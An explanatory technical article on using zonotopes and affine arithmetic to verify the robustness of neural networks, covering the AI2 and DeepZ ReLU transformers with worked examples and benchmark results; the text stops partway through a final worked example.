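# Zonotopes and affine arithmetic for verifying neural networks

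## What is a zonotope, and how does it describe a network's activations?

A zonotope is the convex, symmetric shape formed by all the points that can be reached from a centre by moving a limited distance back or forth along each of several fixed directions. In the plane, it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long, such as a rectangle or a regular hexagon. Researchers who verify neural networks use zonotopes to enclose all the values that the neurons can take as the input varies over some region. If the enclosure at the output contains only acceptable outputs, the network behaves acceptably on every input in the region, including untested ones. The calculations use affine arithmetic, a method for computing with uncertain numbers that two computer scientists published in 1993 for computer graphics.

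### The verification problem

A feedforward neural network is a function N that turns a vector of n real numbers into a vector of m real numbers, one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. This literature usually uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A classifier outputs one score per label and predicts the label with the highest score.

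Verifying a network N means proving that every input in a set X gives an output in a set Y, written N(X) ⊆ Y. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives an example from ACAS Xu, a family of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. When the intruding aircraft is distant and much slower than one's own, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1500. Engineers can write this condition down because each input is a physical quantity with a plain meaning, but nobody can write down the set of all images that show a pedestrian.

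For images, researchers settle for local robustness. They fix an image x₀ and a radius r, and require the network to give the same label to x₀ and to every image whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most r. These images form an L-infinity ball, which is a cube of side 2r with one dimension per pixel.

Testing cannot settle the question because there are too many inputs to try. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten 8 in which 84 bright pixels can each become brighter independently. At 64-bit precision, that makes more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images. Exact reasoning is also difficult because the problem is NP-hard. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), this is why verifiers for large networks usually use methods that leave some questions unanswered.

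### Enclosures, and what a failed proof means

Such methods mostly come from abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for proving properties of computer programs. Its idea is to stop tracking the exact set of possible values and to track a simpler set that surrounds it. One first picks an abstract domain, meaning a family of shapes with rules for computing on them. The simplest is the family of boxes, which have an independent interval for each neuron. For each layer f one then needs an abstract transformer f#, a rule that maps a shape before the layer to a shape after it. The transformer is sound if the new shape contains every value the layer can really produce:

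f(points of a) ⊆ points of f#(a), for every shape a in the domain.

If each layer's rule is sound, applying the rules in order gives a final shape that contains all of N(X). If that shape lies inside Y, the proof is complete. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) uses the same layer-by-layer scheme and adds that the tightness of the result depends heavily on the kind of shape.

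If the final shape extends outside Y, the result is inconclusive, because the part outside may consist of points that the network never reaches. Gehr and colleagues illustrate this with four input points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and a layer whose first output is y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂. The real values of y₁ are −1, 1, −1 and 2, so the property y₁ ≥ −2 is true. The smallest box around the four points has x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 1 and 3. The best lower bound on y₁ over this box is −3, which is too low to prove the property. A zonotope around the same points gives a lower bound of exactly −2, which does prove it. This zonotope could not prove y₁ ≥ −1.5, although that is also true.

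A verifier therefore needs three possible results. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines a verifier as a function that returns 1 if it has proved local robustness, −1 if it has found an input in the region that gets a different label, and 0 if it has reached no conclusion. Returning −1 requires a concrete input, not just a point in the enclosure that corresponds to a different label.

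Program analysts call the inconclusive case a false alarm. They cannot eliminate it entirely, because no automatic tool can correctly decide every interesting property of every program. *Static Analysis of Numerical Programs and Systems* (Putot, 2013) describes three options: give up automation, give up soundness and miss some errors, or give up completeness and accept false alarms. Zonotope methods give up completeness. For ReLU networks, they do so to save time, since an exact answer can in principle be computed.

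### Affine forms

Boxes take little compute, but they can be imprecise even in very small calculations. Interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore formalised in the 1960s, computes with the two end points of each range. If x lies in [−1, 1], it gives x − x ∈ [−2, 2], although the answer is always 0. This happens because the subtraction rule uses only the end points, which don't show that both intervals describe the same number.

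Less artificial cases go wrong in the same way. *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics* (Comba and Stolfi, 1993) evaluates x(10 − x) for x between 4 and 6. Interval arithmetic gives [16, 36], while the true range is [24, 25], which is twenty times narrower. In a long calculation, the overestimates from successive steps tend to multiply, which Comba and Stolfi called error explosion. A deep network is a long calculation of this type, since each layer mixes quantities that all depend on the same inputs.

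Their remedy was to write each uncertain quantity as an affine form:

x = c + g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … + gₙεₙ

The centre c and the weights g₁, …, gₙ are known numbers. Each ε is a noise symbol, an unknown that may take any value in [−1, 1]. One noise symbol may appear in the forms of several quantities, and it stands for the same unknown value in all of them. An ordinary interval [a, b] becomes an affine form with the midpoint (a + b)/2 as its centre and the half-width (b − a)/2 as the weight of a symbol that occurs nowhere else.

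Getting an interval back is easy. The noise symbols vary independently, so the sum is largest when every term is as large as it can be. The term gᵢεᵢ reaches its maximum |gᵢ| when εᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ, and its minimum −|gᵢ| when the sign is opposite. Hence

x ∈ [c − (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), c + (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)],

and both ends really occur.

Suppose two neurons have the values x = ε₁ and y = ε₁ + 0.5ε₂. By the formula, x lies in [−1, 1] and y in [−1.5, 1.5]. From these intervals alone, we can conclude only that y − x lies in [−2.5, 2.5]. Subtracting the affine forms instead cancels ε₁ and leaves y − x = 0.5ε₂, which gives [−0.5, 0.5], the exact range for these two forms.

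This cancellation makes the method useful for classifiers. If the correct label has the score 2 + ε₁ and a rival label has the score 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, their ranges are [1, 3] and [−0.5, 2.5]. These overlap, so the intervals alone are not enough to show that the correct label always wins. But the correct score minus the rival's is 1 − 0.5ε₂, which is never less than 0.5. To prove local robustness, a verifier does this subtraction for each rival label and checks that the lower bound is positive.

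### From affine forms to a zonotope

Stacking the affine forms of all the neurons in a layer gives a single expression, c + Gε, where c is the vector of centres, ε is the vector of noise symbols, and G is a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per symbol. The zonotope is the set of values that c + Gε takes as ε ranges over all vectors with entries in [−1, 1]. In the two-neuron example, the centre is (0, 0) and G has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.5).

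A row of G, together with its centre, is one neuron's affine form. A column is a generator: the weights that one noise symbol has across all the neurons. (Usage varies. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the name to the symbols themselves, and Lemesle and colleagues give it to the individual weights.)

The shape can also be built from the columns, one generator at a time. In the example, the first generator, (1, 1), stretches the centre into a segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). The second, (0, 0.5), sweeps that segment up and down by half a unit, which produces a slanted parallelogram of area 2. The box with the same ranges has area 6, so two thirds of it consists of combinations of values that the two neurons cannot take.

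A zonotope is symmetric about its centre c. If a choice of symbols ε gives the point c + Gε, then −ε is also allowed and gives c − Gε, the mirror image of the first point through c. A zonotope that encloses an asymmetric set of activations must therefore also contain points outside that set.

More generators give more sides. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, plot the pair x = 20 − 4ε₁ + 2ε₃ + 3ε₄ and y = 10 − 2ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₄. The four symbols produce an octagon inside the rectangle where x runs from 11 to 29 and y from 6 to 14. In three dimensions, the number of faces can already grow with the square of the number of symbols. A program does not need to list the faces, because the centre and the matrix completely describe the zonotope.

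A verifier can also find how far the zonotope extends in a given direction without computing its faces. Goubault and Putot (2009) prove in *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions* that the largest value of a weighted sum t₁x₁ + … + tₚxₚ over a zonotope centred on the origin is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of tG. For any other centre c, the largest value is that sum plus t · c. The range formula for a single neuron is the special case where t has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. To compare two scores, t has a 1, a −1 and zeros elsewhere.

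These shapes get their meaning from a rule that Stolfi and de Figueiredo call the fundamental invariant. At any moment in the calculation, a single assignment of values to the noise symbols makes every affine form equal to the true value of its quantity. For a network, each input in the region has at least one ε for which the forms give the true values of all the neurons.

### Affine layers are exact

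The L-infinity ball from the definition of local robustness is itself a zonotope, so the method starts without any overestimate. The ball's centre is the image x₀ and its matrix is r times the identity, so each pixel is x₀ᵢ + rεᵢ, with its own noise symbol. Any other box of inputs is also a zonotope, such as the set of brightened images in *AI2*, where a pixel of value 0.85 that may rise to 1 becomes 0.925 + 0.075ε. For a greyscale digit of 28 by 28 pixels, the first matrix has at most 784 columns.

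Now apply the affine part of a layer, x ↦ Wx + b, to a point of the zonotope:

W(c + Gε) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)ε.

The right-hand side is a zonotope again, with centre Wc + b and generator matrix WG. The layer maps the old zonotope exactly onto the new one, so the step adds no error and needs no new noise symbols. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) states a stronger result, that the equality still holds for the remaining slice when the values of some symbols are fixed. The layer therefore preserves the link between inputs and activations as well as the overall shape.

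Their running example has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, which one writes as x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂. The first layer computes the sum and the difference:

z₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, with range [0, 2]

z₂ = 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂, with range [−1, 1]

If the next layer added these two values, the affine forms would give 1 + ε₁, which equals 2x₁ and has the correct range [0, 2]. Adding the intervals would give [−1, 3]. If a ReLU is applied before the addition, z₁ passes through unchanged because it is never negative. The second neuron's computed input range includes both negative and positive values, which makes it an unstable ReLU, and a zonotope can only approximate its output.

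Convolutional layers need no separate treatment. Gehr and colleagues rewrite a convolution as multiplication by one large matrix in which the filter's weights repeat in shifted positions. For example, a 2 by 2 filter on a 4 by 4 image becomes a matrix with 9 rows and 16 columns. Residual connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one's, amount to adding affine forms. Handling affine layers exactly requires computing the product WG, which takes more computation the more columns G has.

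All this holds for real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have to be rounded. Interval arithmetic stays sound if one rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. Rounding in a chosen direction doesn't work for affine forms. Stolfi and de Figueiredo explain that when two forms share a noise symbol, changing its weight in one of them, in either direction, changes the relation between the two quantities and may make it false. To stay sound, one instead bounds all the rounding errors of the operation, adds up the bounds, and makes the total the weight of a new noise symbol.

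### From computer graphics to program analysis

Comba and Stolfi wanted to find where a ray of light meets a curved surface, and to divide space into cells around such surfaces. Both tasks require guaranteed bounds on a function over a whole region. Verification does too, and in the following decade researchers began applying affine arithmetic to it. Putot dates the first ideas for Fluctuat, an analyser of numerical programs from the French research institute CEA, to 2001, and the work on abstract domains with affine relations to 2002 onwards. Airbus and the French institute for nuclear safety, IRSN, supported the project because they had control software to check. Control theorists were also using zonotopes to enclose the future states of physical systems, but they treated them as purely geometric objects, without recording which input led to which state.

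Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2009), in *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+*, put the domain into APRON, a public library of abstract domains, and this made a direct comparison possible. One of their tests was an industrial routine that approximates the square root of a number A between 16 and 20, so that the right answer lies between 4 and about 4.47. After five steps of the routine the domains in the library gave these bounds:

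| Abstract domain | Bounds on the square root | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.51 to 8.44 | 0.0001 |
| Octagons (limits on sums and differences of two variables) | 0.51 to 7.91 | 0.01 |
| Polyhedra (any linear inequalities) | 2.22 to 6.56 | 310 |
| Taylor1+ (zonotopes) | 3.97 to 4.51 | 0.001 |

Zonotopes beat polyhedra here because the routine contains multiplications, and affine arithmetic has a better rule for those. Every zonotope is a polyhedron, so polyhedra offer a richer set of shapes, but the quality of the transformers also matters.

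The results on loops were weaker. For an industrial digital filter whose output stays between −0.20 and 1.20, Taylor1+ could guarantee only −3.81 to 4.81, about six times as wide as the true range. It took half a second, whereas boxes and octagons found no finite bound and the polyhedra computation was stopped after 24 hours.

Loops and branches caused much of the difficulty in program analysis. An analyser has to merge the results of different execution paths, but the union of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope, and neither is their intersection. A feedforward network has no loops, and most of its arithmetic consists of affine steps, whose effects zonotopes represent exactly. Gehr and colleagues could use APRON's zonotope domain unchanged, but they had to add a way to handle the ReLU, which is a small branch with one rule for positive values and another for negative ones.

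## How is a zonotope carried through a ReLU?

A zonotope passes through an affine layer without error, but no zonotope exactly represents the effect of a ReLU on an unstable neuron. Take a neuron whose input x is ε₁, which lies in [−1, 1]. As x increases, the point (x, ReLU(x)) moves along a flat segment from (−1, 0) to (0, 0), then up a sloping one to (1, 1). Zonotopes are convex and symmetric, but this bent line is neither. Any zonotope that contains the line therefore also contains input-output pairs that the neuron never produces, and the choice of zonotope determines which extra pairs are included.

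Researchers at ETH Zurich published two methods for carrying a zonotope through a ReLU in 2018. AI2 treats the ReLU as a branch in a program and reuses existing operations from program analysis. DeepZ replaces these operations with a short formula for each neuron, which zonotope verifiers still use in 2026.

### AI2 splits the ReLU into two cases

Gehr and colleagues write every layer as an affine map whose matrix depends on which of several conditions the activations satisfy. A ReLU layer is then a chain of steps, one per neuron. Step i leaves the activation vector unchanged if xᵢ ≥ 0 and sets xᵢ to zero if xᵢ < 0. Both maps are affine, so either can be applied to a zonotope exactly. The difficulty arises when a zonotope has points on both sides of xᵢ = 0.

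AI2 handles this with two standard operations on abstract domains. The meet of a shape and a condition is a new shape that contains every point of the old one that satisfies the condition. The join of two shapes is a single shape that contains both of them. The transformer for neuron i works as follows:

1. Take the meet of the zonotope with xᵢ ≥ 0.
2. Take the meet of the original zonotope with xᵢ < 0, and set the i-th entry of the result to zero.
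3. Take the join of the two zonotopes.

If the neuron is stable, one of the meets is empty and AI2 keeps only the other case. The transformer is sound because the meets and the join must include every point in the exact intersections and union they approximate.

This method works with any domain that has a meet, a join and a transformer for affine maps, so Gehr and colleagues could run the same analysis with boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra. It also covers max pooling, a layer that keeps the largest value in each small patch of neurons. A 2 by 2 patch has four cases, one for each neuron that might hold the largest value.

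Their worked example continues the one with the four input points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). After the affine part of the layer, the zonotope around these points is

x₁ = 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, with range [−2, 2]

x₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃, with range [1, 3]

The first neuron is unstable. Gehr and colleagues keep both affine forms and restrict ε₂ to [0, 1] for the meet with x₁ ≥ 0, and to [−1, 0] for the meet with x₁ < 0. Each result is still a zonotope, with a shifted centre and a shorter generator, but it doesn't match the condition exactly. The zonotope for x₁ ≥ 0 still contains a point where x₁ = −1, at ε₁ = −1, ε₂ = 0 and ε₃ = 1.

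Setting x₁ to zero in the negative half leaves the vertical segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3). This segment lies inside the positive half, so the join is the positive half. The second neuron is never negative, so its ReLU step changes nothing.

To prove that all four inputs receive label 2, we must show that y₂ ≥ y₁ at the output. Subtracting the affine forms gives y₂ − y₁ = 2 − ε₂ + ε₃, whose lowest value is 0, so the proof succeeds. This bound is exact, because the input (2, 2) gives both labels a score of 2. However, the same zonotope cannot prove that y₁ ≥ 0, which is true of every ReLU output, because it contains points with y₁ = −1.

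The restriction on ε₂ also excludes some assignments that belong to the positive case. For example, ε₁ = 1, ε₂ = −0.5 and ε₃ = −1 give the first neuron the value 0.5, but the restriction rules this assignment out. The zonotope still contains the resulting point, (0.5, 2), because ε₁ = 0.5, ε₂ = 0 and ε₃ = −0.5 also produce it. So the set of outputs is correct, which is all AI2's proof requires, but the symbols no longer identify which input produced which output.

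### Why meet and join lose precision

Part of a zonotope need not be a zonotope. For example, cutting a square along its diagonal gives two triangles, which are not zonotopes because they have no centre of symmetry. In *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection*, Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010) add that there is not even a best zonotope enclosing the part one wants to keep.

For example, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) has no smallest enclosing zonotope. Adding a fourth corner at (1, 1) makes a square, and adding it at (1, −1) instead makes a parallelogram. Both are zonotopes, and their intersection is the triangle. A smallest enclosing zonotope would have to fit inside both, so it would have to be the triangle itself, which is not a zonotope.

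Ghorbal and colleagues therefore leave the affine forms alone and record what the condition implies for the noise symbols. Their example is a program that takes x between 0 and 10, computes y = x² − x and tests whether y ≥ 0. In affine arithmetic, x = 5 + 5ε₁ and y = 32.5 + 45ε₁ + 12.5ε₂, where ε₂ covers the error from replacing the square with an affine form. If the test fails, ε₁ can be at most −0.444, so x is at most about 2.8, while the true limit is 1. If the test succeeds, ε₁ can still take any value from −1 to 1.

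Even such a weak meet can tighten the bounds a lot. The program then computes x/10 in one branch and x² + 2 in the other, and its true result lies between 0 and 3. Boxes, octagons, polyhedra and plain zonotopes all gave a range at least as wide as [0, 102], whereas zonotopes with restricted symbols gave [0, 9.72].

The join has a similar problem. Goubault and Putot show that their domain has no least upper bounds, only minimal ones, meaning enclosures that cannot be shrunk further, and two shapes may have several of these. One of their constructions averages the two affine forms and puts half of their difference on a new symbol η. For example, if one branch gives 1 + ε₁ and the other gives 1 + 2ε₁, the join is 1 + 1.5ε₁ + 0.5η. Setting η = −ε₁ recovers the first form, and η = ε₁ recovers the second.

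This construction can add one new symbol for every old one, plus one for the centres. Goubault and Putot also give a coarser join that adds at most one new symbol per variable. Both joins take a lot of computation if a verifier has to perform one at every unstable neuron.

They also show that a smaller zonotope may be a worse choice. An example is the function f that returns x + 1 if x ≥ 0 and x − 1 otherwise, for x between −1 and 1. With x = ε₁, the coarser join gives f(x) = ε₁ + η. Subtracting the input leaves η, so f(x) − x lies in [−1, 1], the tightest possible interval. Another zonotope around the same pairs (x, f(x)) fits inside the coarser one and has half the area. But it describes the pairs with two new symbols and drops ε₁, so subtracting the input cancels nothing and gives [−3, 3].

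One way to lose less precision is to delay the join. AI2 can keep a set of zonotopes, which represents their union, and send each one through the network separately. Combining the two cases of a ReLU then loses nothing, because AI2 keeps both in the set. Each unstable neuron could double the number of zonotopes, so Gehr and colleagues fix a limit N. When the set grows beyond N, AI2 repeatedly replaces two zonotopes with their join. It picks the pair whose bounding boxes have the closest centres, since one zonotope is likely to enclose two nearby ones with little wasted space.

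### What AI2 proved

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on networks for two common image collections. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They combined ten images from each collection with six values of a limit δ, from 0.001 to 0.085, which gave 60 properties per collection. A property holds if the image's label stays the same however one brightens the pixels whose value is already at least 1 − δ.

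The largest fully connected networks in the AI2 evaluation had nine layers of 200 neurons. On the MNIST version, AI2 proved 11 of the 60 properties with boxes and 43 with zonotopes. Boxes proved no properties for δ above 0.005. On the CIFAR version, AI2 proved 25 properties with boxes and 35 with zonotopes. The zonotope analysis took less than ten seconds per property on average on the MNIST networks, while polyhedra took several days even on the smallest networks.

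Using sets of up to 64 zonotopes instead of a single zonotope raised the number of MNIST properties proved from 43 to 45. Gehr and colleagues also report that the sets proved more properties at each of four values of δ, which would bring the total to at least 47, so one of their figures must be wrong. In either case, most of the improvement over boxes came from using a single zonotope, and the sets added a little more but required more computation.

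AI2 could also analyse convolutional networks with up to 53,000 neurons. On the MNIST network, boxes proved no properties for δ of 0.025 or more, while zonotopes proved 80% of them at both 0.025 and 0.045, in at most a minute and a half each. On the CIFAR network, an analysis took up to an hour and zonotopes helped less, proving the same properties as boxes at the two largest values of δ.

AI2's main competitor was Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017 that, given enough time, either proves a property or finds a counterexample. On networks of up to about 600 neurons, the two systems proved roughly the same properties, and AI2 proved slightly more only because Reluplex crashed on some of them. On the MNIST network with six layers of 200 neurons, AI2 with sets of 64 zonotopes proved 57 properties and Reluplex proved 3 within the limit of one hour each. On the nine-layer network, Reluplex proved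 no properties but disproved some by finding counterexamples, which AI2 cannot do. When Gehr and colleagues removed the time limit for properties that AI2 had already proved, Reluplex often ran for more than 24 hours.

They also used AI2 to compare ways of training a network to resist attacks. The attack they considered, the fast gradient sign method, moves an image in a single direction computed from the network's gradient. The images along this path form a line segment, which is a zonotope with one generator. For 20 random MNIST images, they searched for the longest segment on which AI2 could prove that the label stays the same. The average length was 0.026 for an undefended network, 0.031 and 0.042 for two defences based on one-step attacks, and 0.209 for training against a stronger attack with many steps. Each test covers only one line of images, so the results don't show that the last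 network resists other attacks.

### DeepZ encloses each ReLU in a parallelogram

AI2's transformer had to work for any abstract domain, so it could not exploit the simple shape of the ReLU. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), found it slow and imprecise, and attributed this to the join. Their replacement, DeepZ, encloses the graph of the ReLU directly, one neuron at a time, without splitting the zonotope.

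Let x be the neuron's input, y its output and [l, u] the computed range of x. If l is positive, y = x, and if u is at most 0, y = 0. Both are exact. If l < 0 < u, DeepZ places the graph between two parallel lines of slope λ, which form a parallelogram with the vertical lines x = l and x = u. The slope λ must still be chosen.

For a slope between 0 and 1, look at the difference ReLU(x) − λx. When x is negative, the difference is −λx, which falls from −λl at the left end to 0 at x = 0. When x is positive, it is (1 − λ)x, which rises from 0 to (1 − λ)u at the right end. So the highest possible lower line is y = λx, and the upper line has to lie above it by the larger of (1 − λ)u and −λl. The area of the parallelogram is this vertical distance times the width u − l, which gives two formulas:

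A₁(λ) = (1 − λ) · u · (u − l), for 0 ≤ λ ≤ u/(u − l)

A₂(λ) = λ · (−l) · (u − l), for u/(u − l) ≤ λ ≤ 1

A₁ decreases as λ grows and A₂ increases, so the area is smallest where the formulas meet. Slopes below 0 or above 1 give larger areas. The formulas meet at λ = u/(u − l), where both equal −ul (positive, since l is negative). With this slope, the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), the two ends of the graph, and the lower line touches the graph at its corner.

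It remains to write the parallelogram as an affine form. The vertical distance between the lines is −ul/(u − l). Let μ be half of that. The line midway between the two is λx + μ, and a new noise symbol covers the distance from it to either edge:

y = λx + μ + με_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Here x stands for the neuron's whole affine form. To apply the formula, a verifier multiplies the centre and all the weights by λ, adds μ to the centre, and gives the new symbol the weight μ. In the generator matrix, this scales one row and adds one column with a single nonzero entry.

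For l = −1 and u = 1, the formula gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. If x = ε₁, then

y = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂.

The parallelogram has corners (−1, −0.5), (−1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1) and an area of 1. A box around the graph would have an area of 2, which A₁ also gives for λ = 0.

The error is largest when zero is in the middle of the range. For a range of the same width from −0.2 to 1.8, λ is 0.9 and μ is only 0.09. As l approaches 0, λ approaches 1 and μ approaches 0, so the formula approaches the exact rule y = x.

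### What the parallelogram gains and loses

The smallest convex shape around the graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its area is −ul/2, half that of DeepZ's parallelogram. No zonotope containing the graph has a smaller area than DeepZ's, because zonotopes are centrally symmetric and any centrally symmetric convex shape that contains a triangle has at least twice the triangle's area.

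A NIPS reviewer of *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018) asked why the method uses a parallelogram when an earlier verifier, Planet, already used the triangle. The parallelogram makes neuron ranges easier to compute. The triangle is not a zonotope, so describing it requires adding linear inequalities to the affine forms. Finding a neuron's range would then mean solving a linear program instead of adding up absolute values, and a verifier needs the ranges of all the neurons in a layer before it can apply their ReLUs.

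The parallelogram also contains negative outputs. In the example with l = −1 and u = 1, the computed range of y is [−0.5, 1], although a ReLU never goes below 0. A box would give [0, 1], which is tighter for this neuron alone. The parallelogram helps when a later layer combines y with something that depends on the same input. For example, the true range of x − y is [−1, 0]. The affine forms give −0.25 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.25ε₂, which has the range [−1, 0.5], while the boxes give [−2, 1].

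*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) shows that if we also know a box that cuts off part of the zonotope before the ReLU, we can build a strictly smaller output zonotope than DeepZ's.

With the new formula, we can also finish the small network of Athavale and colleagues. Its first layer gave z₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ and z₂ = 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂. The ReLU leaves z₁ alone and turns z₂, whose range is [−1, 1], into 0.25 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃. If the next layer adds the two neurons, it gets

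1.25 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃,

with the range [0, 2.5]. The true range is [0, 2], and intervals alone would give [0, 3]. The zonotope thus removes half of the overestimate.

But DeepZ's formula does not beat AI2's case split on every problem. In AI2's own example, the unstable neuron has the range [−2, 2], so λ and μ are both 0.5. The difference between the two scores becomes

y₂ − y₁ = 1.5 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.75ε₃ − 0.5ε₄.

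DeepZ's lower bound is −0.5, so it can't prove the property that AI2 proved with a bound of exactly 0. No other slope gives a better bound here. AI2 succeeds because it handles both neurons together, and the zeroed half happens to fit inside the positive half, so the join loses no precision. DeepZ handles the first neuron using no information about the second except their shared symbols, and the new symbol it introduces always loses some precision.

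Singh and colleagues proved that their formula has the smallest area in the plane of x and y among approximations that change only the affine form of y. The proof covers one neuron and does not show whether the formula also gives the best bound at the network's output. They considered minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope but rejected this because it would take too much computation.

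The method is fast because it changes only one affine form per neuron. The work for each neuron is proportional to the number of noise symbols, and neurons in the same layer can be processed in parallel. AI2, by contrast, uses a chain of steps in which each step changes the zonotope that the next one receives.

The same approach works for other activation functions. For the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh, Singh and colleagues again minimise the area of a parallelogram, whose slope is the smaller of the function's slopes at l and u.

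The ReLU formula is still the standard one in 2026. Athavale and colleagues use the same scheme, with one new generator per unstable ReLU. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, use the same λ and μ for ordinary networks and design a similar rule for quantised ones, which store their activations as small integers. In a quantised network, the activation function rounds its input to the nearest integer, then cuts off the result at 0 and at some maximum, so its graph is a staircase between two flat pieces. Debbas and colleagues enclose this graph between two parallel lines and prove that no closer pair of parallel lines can enclose it. Treating the rounding and the cutting off as a single operation adds one noise symbol per neuron, instead of the two needed for separate approximations.

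### The same bounds from other methods

Other groups arrived at the same approximation in 2018 without using zonotopes. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, introduced a verifier called Fast-Lin, which bounds each unstable ReLU by

(u/(u − l)) · x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (u/(u − l)) · (x − l).

These are the two long edges of DeepZ's parallelogram. Fast-Lin works backward from the neuron being bounded to the input, multiplying the weight matrices and slopes together instead of tracking noise symbols. This gives linear upper and lower bounds on that neuron as functions of the network's input. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) confirms that DeepZ and Fast-Lin give numerically identical bounds.

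Jordan and colleagues prove a similar result for a third method, which Eric Wong and Zico Kolter derived using dual linear programs. At every layer, this method computes the smallest box around DeepZ's zonotope. The NIPS reviewer had noticed these similarities and thought they cast doubt on how new the core idea was. For ReLU networks, DeepZ added a full zonotope at every layer, where the dual method gives a box, and protection against rounding errors, which Fast-Lin lacks.

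Fast-Lin's bounds agree with DeepZ's, so tests of Fast-Lin also indicate how tight DeepZ is. On small networks, where Reluplex could find the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input, Weng and colleagues certified between a third and a half of the exact distance. Their methods ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

### What DeepZ proved

Singh and colleagues compared DeepZ with AI2 and Fast-Lin on an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons. They used each verifier to try to prove local robustness for L-infinity balls around the first 100 test images. DeepZ proved as much as Fast-Lin and was up to 2.5 times faster. AI2 was slower than both and proved clearly less, so any advantage the case split has on a two-neuron example did not carry over to this network.

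The larger tests used networks with tens of thousands of neurons:

| Images | Network | Hidden neurons | Radius ε | Properties verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST | Skip (residual) | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
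| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

DeepZ verified 97% of properties on ConvSuper, which has 88,500 neurons, and Singh and colleagues put this result in their abstract. But they had trained all the networks in this table to be verifiable, using DiffAI, a system that computes with enclosures during training. The NIPS reviewer pointed out that such networks are much easier to verify than ordinary ones. The table therefore shows that DeepZ can handle networks of this size, but not that it could prove anything about an ordinary network with 88,500 neurons.

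The effect of training varied in the other tests. On a small convolutional CIFAR network, DeepZ verified more properties after robust training, and it verified 75% of them at ε = 0.01 when the network was trained with DiffAI. On a fully connected CIFAR network, training against attacks made little difference to what DeepZ could prove.

For ConvBig at ε = 0.3, DeepZ was inconclusive on 63% of the images. Another NIPS reviewer suggested running attacks on the same images, because no verifier could prove robustness for an image that was successfully attacked.

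On the small MNIST network, DeepZ also became slower as ε grew. A larger ball gives the neurons wider ranges, so more of them are unstable, and each unstable neuron adds a noise symbol that every later layer has to process.

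## What do shared noise symbols preserve, and how tight are the bounds?

DeepZ's ReLU step scales the affine form of an unstable neuron and adds an error term with a new noise symbol. The scaled part allows terms from the same input to cancel in later layers, but the error term adds combinations of values that the network never produces. Networks with two inputs and two hidden neurons are small enough to work out both effects exactly.

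### A property the zonotope proves and the box does not

The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], so we write them as x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂. The hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output is y = h₁ − h₂ + 1.5. We want to prove that y is always positive.

The inputs to the two ReLUs are

z₁ = 2 + ε₁ + ε₂, with range [0, 4]

z₂ = ε₁ − ε₂, with range [−2, 2]

The first neuron is stable, so h₁ = z₁. The second is unstable. With l = −2 and u = 2, DeepZ's formula gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, and therefore

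h₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃, with range [−1, 2]

y = 3 + 0.5ε₁ + 1.5ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, with range [0.5, 5.5]

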